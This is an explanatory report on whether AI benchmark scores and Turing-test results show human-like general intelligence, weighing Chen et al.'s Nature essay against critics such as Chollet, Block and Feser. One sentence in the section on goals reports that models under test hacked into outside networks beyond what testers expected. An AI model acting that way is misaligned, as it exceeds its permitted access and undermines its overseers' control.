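# Whether benchmark scores at or above human level show human-like general intelligence

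## What the question asks

Large language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers judge them mostly by tests, many of which were written for people or modelled on tests that were, such as university entrance papers, bar exams and graduate science questions. The best models now match or beat human experts on a growing number of these tests. Some developers and researchers read the scores as evidence that machines have, or nearly have, the general intelligence of a person. Others think the scores show skill at the tests and little else. A third group accepts that the models have general intelligence but doubts that it resembles ours.

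The argument gained practical importance in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra and said that artificial general intelligence may have arrived or may be imminent, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Readers need to know where the scores come from before they can judge such a claim.

### From answers to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. The simplest kind is a long multiple-choice test. Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes one called MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 16,000 questions on 57 topics, from anatomy to law. A program gives the model the questions, compares its answers with an answer key and reports the percentage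 that match. This percentage doesn't show which questions the model missed.

Scoring rules matter more than an outsider might expect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many of these tests, gives no points for a reply in the wrong format, so a model can score below random guessing. When answers are open-ended, the scorer has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, uses a second language model to do this for one of its tests, according to its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm's Intelligence Index combines nine tests into one number, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. One of the nine gives no credit for any task in which the model breaks a safety rule, and 5% of the whole index depends on how rarely a model makes up an answer. These choices are defensible,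 but another firm could make different ones and get a different ranking.

How many attempts count is another such choice, and it can change a score a lot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When a family counted only if the model got every variant right on every repeat, the same models averaged 85.8% on the same prompts. The team kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had already answered incorrectly, so the strict figure does not estimate everyday reliability.

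A percentage alone cannot show that a model is at human level, so researchers compare it with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The baseline depends heavily on the group. GPQA, a set of graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has several baselines, which the benchmark catalogue LabIndex lists together. Experts in the question's field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that were clear in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields, with unrestricted use of the web, scored 34%, where guessing gives 25%. They spent more than 30 minutes on average, according to the GPQA abstract that LLM Stats reproduces.

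Experts scored 81.3% on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that most developers now report. Vals AI, another testing firm, explains that the Diamond questions are ones that expert validators had answered correctly, so the selection itself raises the expert score. A model that scores 70% would thus be above or below "human level" on GPQA depending on which people and which questions are used for the comparison.

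### Where models stand on expert tests

When GPQA appeared, its makers' best GPT-4-based system scored 39%, close to the score of the outsiders who could search the web. The highest GPQA Diamond score now listed by LLM Reference, an aggregator of test results, is 96.4%, from Epoch AI's October 2026 run of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 96.0% for that model. Both scores are far above the experts' 81.3% and leave little room for improvement. There may be none, because about 8% of the questions may be invalid, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by LabIndex. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 96% must be matching the answer key on some questions that have no sound answer.

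Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to build a harder test. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed 2,500 questions, on matters such as the translation of a Palmyrene tomb inscription or the tendons of a hummingbird. The makers threw out every question that a leading model could answer at the time, so the first scores were bound to be low. In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, and by January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). OpenAI's table of September 2026 lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% and Astra at 57.2%. The newer runs allowed tools, which may explain some of the rise. More recently, Claude Fable 5.2 leads and GPT-6.2 Astra is second on HLE-Diamond, a version of 1,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

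Astra came even closer to the maximum score in mathematics, solving 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a small set of research-level problems. OpenAI's previous model solved 83.0%. OpenAI's table doesn't include human scores, so calling Astra's result "above human level" is a guess, though a plausible one, that few mathematicians could match it.

In November 2026 a reporter gave Claude Opus 5.5 the English reading and mathematics papers of South Korea's university entrance exam. The model answered all 74 questions correctly, in under five minutes by its own estimate. In the same trial, the free version of ChatGPT answered 32 of the 46 mathematics questions correctly (*It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, The Korea Times). The test was informal, used different settings and tools for each model, and left out the listening part.

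Developers also point to work that no exam contains. Anthropic's own announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), claims that the company's new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Models of the same generation score low on other tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on agentic work, in which a model carries out a task by itself over many steps, in fields such as chip design, law and materials science. The best model scored 12%.

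Whoever writes a test decides how hard to make it, so neither the 12% nor the 97.6% measures intelligence on an absolute scale.

### Three inferences inside "human-level"

Suppose a model beats the experts on GPQA Diamond and somebody calls it human-level. If they mean more than the score, they are making three further inferences, each of which needs its own evidence: from the score to an ability (the model can do graduate science), from several abilities to general intelligence, and from general intelligence to a mind like a human one.

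A student can get a high score without understanding the subject. If he learns last year's answers by heart, he can get full marks on a paper that repeats them, then be unable to answer the same questions a week later when the teacher changes the numbers. Examiners can mostly accept this risk with people, because what a person must understand to pass carries over to the job. A good result in the bar exam, for example, does help to predict a competent lawyer. According to the University of Sydney article, nothing similar holds for models, and an AI's exam result measures only its performance on the exam. The comparison with cramming doesn't support so strong a claim. It shows that a score can come without the ability, but experiments are needed to find out whether that has happened in a given model.

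In at least one well-documented case, a model did well on a test partly without using the ability the test was meant to measure. The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense, requires working out what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the owner must get "it" repaired, where "it" could be the tree or the roof. A person thinks of storms and builders, but a model can choose the roof simply because its training text has many more repaired roofs than repaired trees. Ananya recounts how Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a model that had scored above 80% on the challenge in some cases, on versions of the sentences that no longer made sense. It still picked the "right" answer at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give at most 50%, so word statistics accounted for part of its success. RoBERTa is a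 small, old model, and the result does not show how today's systems pass their exams. But it supports a remark by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Ananya, that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them at the ability. Researchers use "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and "contamination" for the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

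A pocket calculator can multiply, take roots and work out logarithms better than any person. It can do this for numbers nobody has ever typed into it, so it has not just memorized the answers, but nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Musser describes the difference in terms of two dimensions. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Level and generality can vary separately, and a high score is mainly evidence of level. Testing more abilities helps to show generality only if they are of different kinds. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and all of the exam's questions have fixed answers that a grader can check. Its makers wrote that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence".

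The step from general intelligence to a human-like mind is harder to illustrate, because there is no machine that everyone agrees is generally intelligent, but a chess engine offers a limited example. It is general within chess, in that it plays well from positions that have never occurred before, and no grandmaster can beat it. Yet it chooses moves by examining far more positions than any human could, while a grandmaster looks at a few lines that seem promising. If a machine can play chess this well without using human methods, machines may be able to do the same in other areas.

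According to Musser's article, people who lose their language through brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language in humans is a distinct faculty. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who believes language models are already general, says the models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. If he is right on both points, language models are generally intelligent but organized differently from human minds.

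### General intelligence, AGI and human-like

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things. In this report, general intelligence means at least competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. People disagree about what else it requires, such as the ability to learn new things quickly or from little data.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence at about the human level. There is no agreed definition, and Musser shows how much the term's usage has changed. By some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether the machine is conscious. Ben Goertzel, who took up the term when it was still unfashionable, regards the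 human level as an arbitrary point on the way to greater intelligence.

A system is human-like to the extent that its strengths, errors and methods resemble those of people. Two test-takers with the same total score can differ in all three. A cognitive profile is useful for comparing a system with people because it describes the system's level of ability in separate areas, such as memory, reasoning and perception. Researchers call a profile jagged when it is uneven by human standards, with the system solving hard tasks but failing easy ones.

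Commentators already mix these terms. According to the blogger thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", which implies that it is nearly general but not human-like. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Microsoft's 2023 paper on GPT-4, reported early signs of AGI but also remarked that the model's patterns of intelligence were not human-like. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but a person who could solve such problems would seldom have so much trouble understanding a request. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, makes a more modest claim on OpenAI's launch page. He credits Astra with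 "human parity on the benchmark", which leaves all three inferences open.

### Three views and five questions

Three views of the matter have serious defenders:

- Broad performance at human level, over enough kinds of task, is general intelligence, whatever goes on inside the machine.
- High scores show skill, which training can supply in any quantity, and general intelligence is something else that the scores do not measure.
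- The intelligence is real and strong, but its pattern of strengths, errors and methods is not the human one.

Their defenders part company over five questions, all of them at least partly open to experiment:

1. When a model scores "at human level", what exactly does the comparison with people measure?
2. Does a model's skill carry over to tasks unlike those it met in training?
3. Do abilities go together in models as they do in people, so that strength in one area is a fair sign of strength in others?
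4. Do models find hard what people find hard, and do they make the same mistakes?
5. When a model gets the right answer, does it get there by anything like human reasoning?

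## The view that broad human-level performance is general intelligence

The idea that broad human-level performance amounts to general intelligence goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of behaviour. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to pass as the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which. Interrogators may bring up anything that can be put in writing, including chess and mathematics, so Turing expected the test to cover almost every field of human activity.

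Turing's case for the test is that machines should be judged by the same standard as people. People cannot inspect each other's thoughts, so they judge each other's intelligence by words and actions. If nobody could tell a machine's words from a person's, there would be no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. But Turing wrote far more about thinking than about intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, counts a single use of the word "intelligence" in the paper after its title. The link between Turing's game and general intelligence comes partly from later readers.

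### GPT-4.5 in the imitation game

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a three-party version of the test, which no program had passed before. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each interrogator talked with a person and an AI system on a split screen for five minutes, then chose which one was human. The AI systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were told to adopt a particular character in some games but not in others. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators mistook the AI system for the human.

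| System | Both groups | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with character | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa with character | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| LLaMa without character | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5 without character | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o without character | 21 | 17 | 25 |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people, since two equally convincing witnesses would each be chosen half the time. GPT-4.5 played a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes in fragments with some slang and doesn't know much about the world. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were not just guessing. They recognized it as a machine most of the time, though some who mistook it for a human said it was too rude to be an AI.

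The experiment is solid. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, repeated the study on a second population and had every interrogator compare the machine directly with a person. It is less clear how far the result supports a claim of general intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who judged a witness human because he didn't know something tended to be right, so a model had to hide some of its knowledge to pass, and GPT-4.5 had instructions to do so. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. They also remark that models are flexible partly because they take on new characters easily. That is fair, but taking on characters is one ability, and a five-minute chat doesn't test many others. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that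 people still disagree about whether language models have passed the test, and about whether passing would show that they think.

### Breadth, depth and three tiers

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes, using the Turing test only as the lowest step in a longer argument. The article is an invited comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, so it is an essay and not a report of new experiments. It is by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test study) and David Danks, who works on philosophy, data science and policy.

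They start from the common informal definition that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then require breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. Instead, they rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

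Johnson explains in an account for the authors' university that the article also doesn't require a generally intelligent system to be free of mistakes, master every field, work the way a brain works or be cleverer than a human. People make mistakes, and nobody masters every field. The comparison is therefore with an individual person rather than the combined best of humanity, so a model can still qualify if it is worse than number theorists at number theory and worse than physicists at physics.

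One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a thread on a philosophy blog, finds this definition too generous. The contributor expects more from models because they have memory, data and energy that no person has, and compares the claim to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. The objection shows that the definition leaves out the resources needed to acquire abilities, not that models lack those abilities. Anyone who thinks that intelligence lies in learning with few resources will reject the definition for that reason.

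Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three levels. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level would require revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say the best models of early 2026 have reached the first two levels. They don't require revolutionary discoveries for general intelligence, because hardly any human has made one.

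In early 2026 the evidence for the expert level was strongest in mathematics, though some of it was weaker than it looked. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), a sympathetic summary of the article, lists new theorems among the models' achievements. A contributor to Leiter Reports quotes a paper from the same period on open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the paper, earlier AI-assisted work on four of these questions was first announced as new but turned out to repeat the existing literature, and the right expert could easily have settled any of the questions in the paper's own collection. Later results, such as GPT-6 Astra's on FrontierMath Tier 4, have made this doubt less pressing.

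Practical reasoning is harder to establish. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, says that models decide cases like law students rather than judges. Judges' written opinions give the relevant facts and legal doctrines, but their decisions sometimes also depend on policy or political preferences that the opinions leave out, so a model that learns from the opinions is not exposed to those reasons. Another contributor objected that this is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That may be so, but the expert tier is a claim about performance, so Leiter's example counts against it if he has the facts right.

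In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, the philosopher Edward Feser objects that the article never says what intelligence is. He finds its definition circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually just tasks that take intelligence. He also finds it too broad, because defining intelligence by performance doesn't distinguish it from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal doesn't distinguish it from pyrite. In his view, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, and people can do mathematics and science because they have this capacity.

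A defender can admit that the article contains no theory of intelligence. But people told gold from pyrite long before modern chemistry, by weight, softness and behaviour in fire. These tests worked because pyrite fails some of them. A wide enough range of tasks could likewise distinguish intelligence from imitations, provided that every imitation fails at least one of them. Feser's objection is decisive only if an imitation could pass every test, and the dispute would then be about how much any behaviour can prove rather than about the definition of intelligence.

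### From behaviour to intelligence

Chen and his co-authors extend Turing's demand for equal treatment from one test to many. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that no single test is definitive but that evidence accumulates, for machines as for people. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best account for the facts. Models do well at many kinds of task, and in people we explain such a range by general intelligence. The main rival explanation is that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it. If so, they should fail at truly new problems, yet they have solved some whose solutions nobody had published. On this reasoning, general intelligence explains the facts better. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the conclusion in a published reply.

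Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics who commented on both blogs, thinks the inference leaves out relevant evidence. He imagines a look-up table with a suitable reply to every possible series of messages. A machine that merely looked up its replies would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He adds that we know more about people than their answers, for example that they have human brains and went to school. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that fruit is real, but should stop relying on a glance after learning that many people have been making fakes.

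The look-up table refutes the view that intelligence simply is good performance. Chen et al. need only claim that performance is evidence of intelligence, and that the strength of this evidence depends on which other explanations are realistic. A complete table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so no actual model works that way. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that an unintelligent system can in principle produce the behaviour. It does show this, but it doesn't show how likely a given model is to be such a system. His fruit example is a stronger objection, because how a model came about is part of the evidence, and an inference to the best explanation should not ignore it.

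In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that knowing how models work undermines the whole comparison. He says that the article treats minds and models as two black boxes that can be compared only by their outputs, and he calls this symmetry "fictitious". We get the concept of intelligence from human minds, which we don't fully understand, and we have no explanation for what people do other than intelligence. Engineers built language models on a known principle, the statistical optimization of token prediction (a token is a word or a piece of one). Vannacci thinks this principle already explains what models do, so there is no need to add understanding or intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism alone cannot fully explain.

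But token prediction explains very little about any particular answer. A model that solves research problems and one that can barely finish a sentence both predict tokens, so something else must account for the difference. Leon Bergen admits, in Johnson's account, that "we do not understand why we were successful". Developers also no longer train models on prediction alone. As a contributor to Leiter Reports points out, they reward models for reaching answers that a checker can verify. Vannacci's condition is also odd, because no machine whose workings we fully understood could meet it, yet people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. The asymmetry is still real. Passing a law exam is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a student, because the model may have read a large share of everything ever written about law and the student hasn't.

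Feser doesn't think evidence can settle this. He points out that stage magicians work by sleight of hand, so however good their tricks become, nobody concludes that the best explanation is real magic. He argues that a program likewise responds to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so a better program is only a more convincing simulation. He takes this from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. Chen and his co-authors require less than Searle does. They say a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. Searle's room could give such predictions, and Ali Hasan complains on Daily Nous that their article doesn't address the conflict.

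Feser's comparison with magicians assumes what it is meant to prove. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand cannot produce magic, but whether a computer can produce understanding is the point in dispute. Neurons respond to chemical and electrical signals rather than to meanings, yet people understand things. Simulating an activity is also sometimes equivalent to doing it. A simulated addition gives the correct sum, although a simulated storm produces no rain. If reasoning is like addition in this respect, Feser's argument fails. If it is like a storm, no benchmark score can show that a computer reasons.

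### Bodies, goals and learning

Some critics say that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and his co-authors reply that we would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and spoke to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, was no less intelligent for his physical limits. Daniel Story points out in the Daily Nous discussion that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismiss as human-centred bias the demand that a machine do the physical part of it. Limiting the definition to tasks a person can do at a keyboard would remove this inconsistency, but it would also make their claim narrower than their headline. Will Conner adds that a body matters as a source of feedback from the world, and that Hawking did have a body.

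A more serious objection is that models mostly act when a user sets them a task. Chen and his colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question, and conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. A contributor to Leiter Reports replies that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent being has to work out what is worth doing. If a user must always do this, the contributor argues, the general intelligence belongs to the user. Another contributor answers that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end, and that companies keep their products from forming their own goals because it would be dangerous. Later events partly support this answer. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions incidents in which models under test hacked into outside networks,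 going beyond what people expected of them. The models evidently found means that nobody had specified, though the testers set the tasks.

Models also state falsehoods with confidence, which the industry calls hallucination. The article responds that humans have false memories and biases too, and often assert them just as firmly. Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that "hallucination" covers two different things, because models can make kinds of mistakes that people never make. Another commenter observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where his knowledge ends, while a model's errors are unpredictable. Both points suggest that models are unlike humans, but they count against general intelligence only if the errors are frequent enough to spoil performance.

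Slow learning is a more serious objection, since children pick up a concept from a few examples and models need vast amounts of data. Chen et al. reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach his level plays as well as one who took a single year. This reply works for chess, where the player has already learned the skill and the game stays the same, but it works less well for general intelligence, which includes coping with unfamiliar tasks and so depends heavily on how fast one learns.

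### A human level without a human pattern

Chen and his co-authors claim that models have the range and level of human abilities, not that they have human minds, though "human-level" in the article's title could suggest both. They describe the machines' intelligence as alien, and one reader on Leiter Reports takes this to mean that they do not credit models with human intelligence at all. Belkin speaks of "more kinds of minds than we had previously entertained". Mindplex gives the example of a model that solves a complex bioengineering problem and then miscounts the letters in a word. This does not contradict Chen and his co-authors, because they never said that a model would have the same strengths and weaknesses as a person.

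The Turing test is awkward evidence for this kind of view because it measures how humanlike a system seems. When GPT-4.5 wasn't told to play a character, it usually lost to the human witnesses in the games with students, though it was the same model with the same knowledge. Judged by breadth and depth, it was just as intelligent in the games it lost as in the games it won.

### The claims of September 2026

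Company leaders made a similar claim that autumn, without the definition. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported the launch on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived".

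Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI didn't formally repeat Brockman's claim in its launch materials. The company's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the definition in *Nature*, which treats autonomy and economic value as irrelevant to intelligence. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step business process. These scores give little support to the view that Astra meets the Charter's standard, but they can't settle the question without human scores for comparison.

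It is also not obvious why Astra should be the first model to count as generally intelligent. Chen and his co-authors thought that models had reached general intelligence by February, and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote on Leiter Reports that this had happened more than two years before that. Astra is a strange choice if the criterion is broad performance, because Live Science reports that it scored no higher than OpenAI's previous model on Artificial Analysis' combined index. It was much better at some things and worse at others, including customer support and reasoning over long documents.

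A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on artificial general intelligence, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that the field has no generally accepted test. The proposals include Turing's game, tests for robots, and employment as a test. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage suggested ten very different tasks, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra has been tested on several newer benchmarks, including the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around it. The comparison has evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a system must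 create something that its designers cannot explain by its design. Astra has not been tested on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

The society also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra's role was to formalize and verify it. The three tiers in *Nature* are open to the same criticism. The Turing test result came from GPT-4.5, while an enhanced version of Google's Gemini was among the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A calculator and a chess program have two skills between them, but that makes neither more general. A single current model may well cover both the Turing-test and the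 expert tier, but confirming this would require giving one model all the tests.

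## The view that high scores show skill and not general intelligence

Even if a single model passed every test that Chen and his co-authors rely on, some critics would still not call it generally intelligent. They think a high score shows skill at the tasks in the test, and that a machine can be very skilled at those tasks without being able to handle much else. Their arguments for this view are quite different, and some are better than others.

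### Buying skill

A developer can make a program better at a game by writing expert knowledge into it or by letting it practise for millions of games. Either method raises the score, but it may not make the program any better at learning a different game. ARC Prize argues that developers can use unlimited prior knowledge or training data to give a system skill, and that this hides how well the system itself can generalise.

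The AI researcher François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, turned this idea into a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Intelligence, he proposed, is "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks for the knowledge and experience it uses. Leaving out some averaging over different courses of training, his formula for one task is:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

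The full measure averages this over all the tasks in the chosen range and gives more weight to the tasks that matter more. Chollet takes his units from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The terms mean the following:

- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches on the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing from the simplest program that handles all the training cases. It is zero if that program also solves the real task, and close to one if it is hardly any help.
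- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, again as a share of the solution. Information that the system fails to retain counts again each time it comes up.

Two hypothetical programs learn an unfamiliar board game and end up winning 80% of their games against the same opponent. For both, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and the priors are 0.2 (all values here are invented). Program A learns something from every game, so its experience is only 0.3. Program B forgets most of what it sees and has to meet the same situations many times, so its experience is 1.3. Chollet's formula divides the generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, which gives 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 for A and 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4 for B. By this formula A is three times as intelligent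 as B on this task, although a benchmark would give both programs 80%.

ARC Prize builds its definition of AGI on this one. A system qualifies if it matches the learning efficiency of humans, whatever its scores.

Intelligence is probably more than learning efficiency. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue from 2024, one speaker has always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. The other doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That seems right. An elderly judge may take far longer than a student to learn a new computer program and still reason better about a difficult case, and few people would call the student more intelligent for learning the program faster. Chen and his co-authors make a similar point with their example of a slow-learning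 chess master.

Chollet's criticism of benchmarks holds even if his definition covers only part of intelligence. If general intelligence includes the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, and developers can raise a score without improving that ability, then the score alone can't establish general intelligence.

Nobody can calculate the formula's exact value for a real model, because it depends on the length of the shortest program for a job, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find that length. Researchers have to approximate the value with tests that limit how much prior knowledge and practice can help. Chollet's puzzles are an attempt at this, since they rely on knowledge close to what people are born with. Models' scores on them are some evidence of whether skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

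*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should stop looking for a hidden quality called intelligence and instead judge a model by its expected performance over a wide population of tasks. Part of the evidence is that models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles don't necessarily rank higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. But voters may also reward tone and layout, so a weak relation between the two rankings doesn't show that the puzzles fail to measure intelligence.

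They also imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for all three games, another trains one for only handball and badminton, and the third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" for every sport. Only the robot trained for all three does well. But this result follows from the story's stipulation that no single athletic ability could meet the conflicting demands of the three games. The story also leaves out how quickly each robot could learn a fourth sport, such as tennis, which Chollet would want to know.

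Dhar and her co-authors note that average scores can mislead, because one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another with the same average only on the hardest. They add a measure of generality, which is one divided by the spread of a model's successes across the range of difficulty. But this measure can give a weaker model a higher score. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, and another does the same up to difficulty 10, the formula gives the first a generality of about 0.31 and the second about 0.11, although the second can do everything the first can. The formula measures how predictable a model's successes are, so it needs a separate measure of how far they extend up the range of difficulty.

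Their main proposal, the average over many tasks, has the same weakness as a single benchmark. Somebody has to choose the tasks, and if developers have trained the model on the same kinds of tasks, the average partly reflects that training.

### A table of every conversation

Long before Maudlin imagined his look-up table, the philosopher Ned Block described one in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything someone might say to it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

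Block notes that people can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. He imagines a large and clever team that writes down every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. It can continue this way for an hour without a mistake. Yet Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to the people who wrote the list.

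Block uses an example to show that he means "intelligence" in its ordinary sense. A man named Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once. He waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first. His play looks brilliant until we learn how he does it, because we already discount a performance that only reproduces someone else's intelligence.

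Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He rules out only processing that is too simple, such as looking up stored conversations. He doesn't require the processing to be human, and would still call Martians intelligent if they talked and traded with us as equals but had a psychology very different from ours.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. Block's own rough calculation starts from an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10<sup>15</sup> of these make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

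In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated how long a test a memorizing machine could pass under the laws of physics. A given volume of space can hold only a limited amount of information, and the machine needs time to retrieve each answer. His summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), gives the limit as a few seconds.

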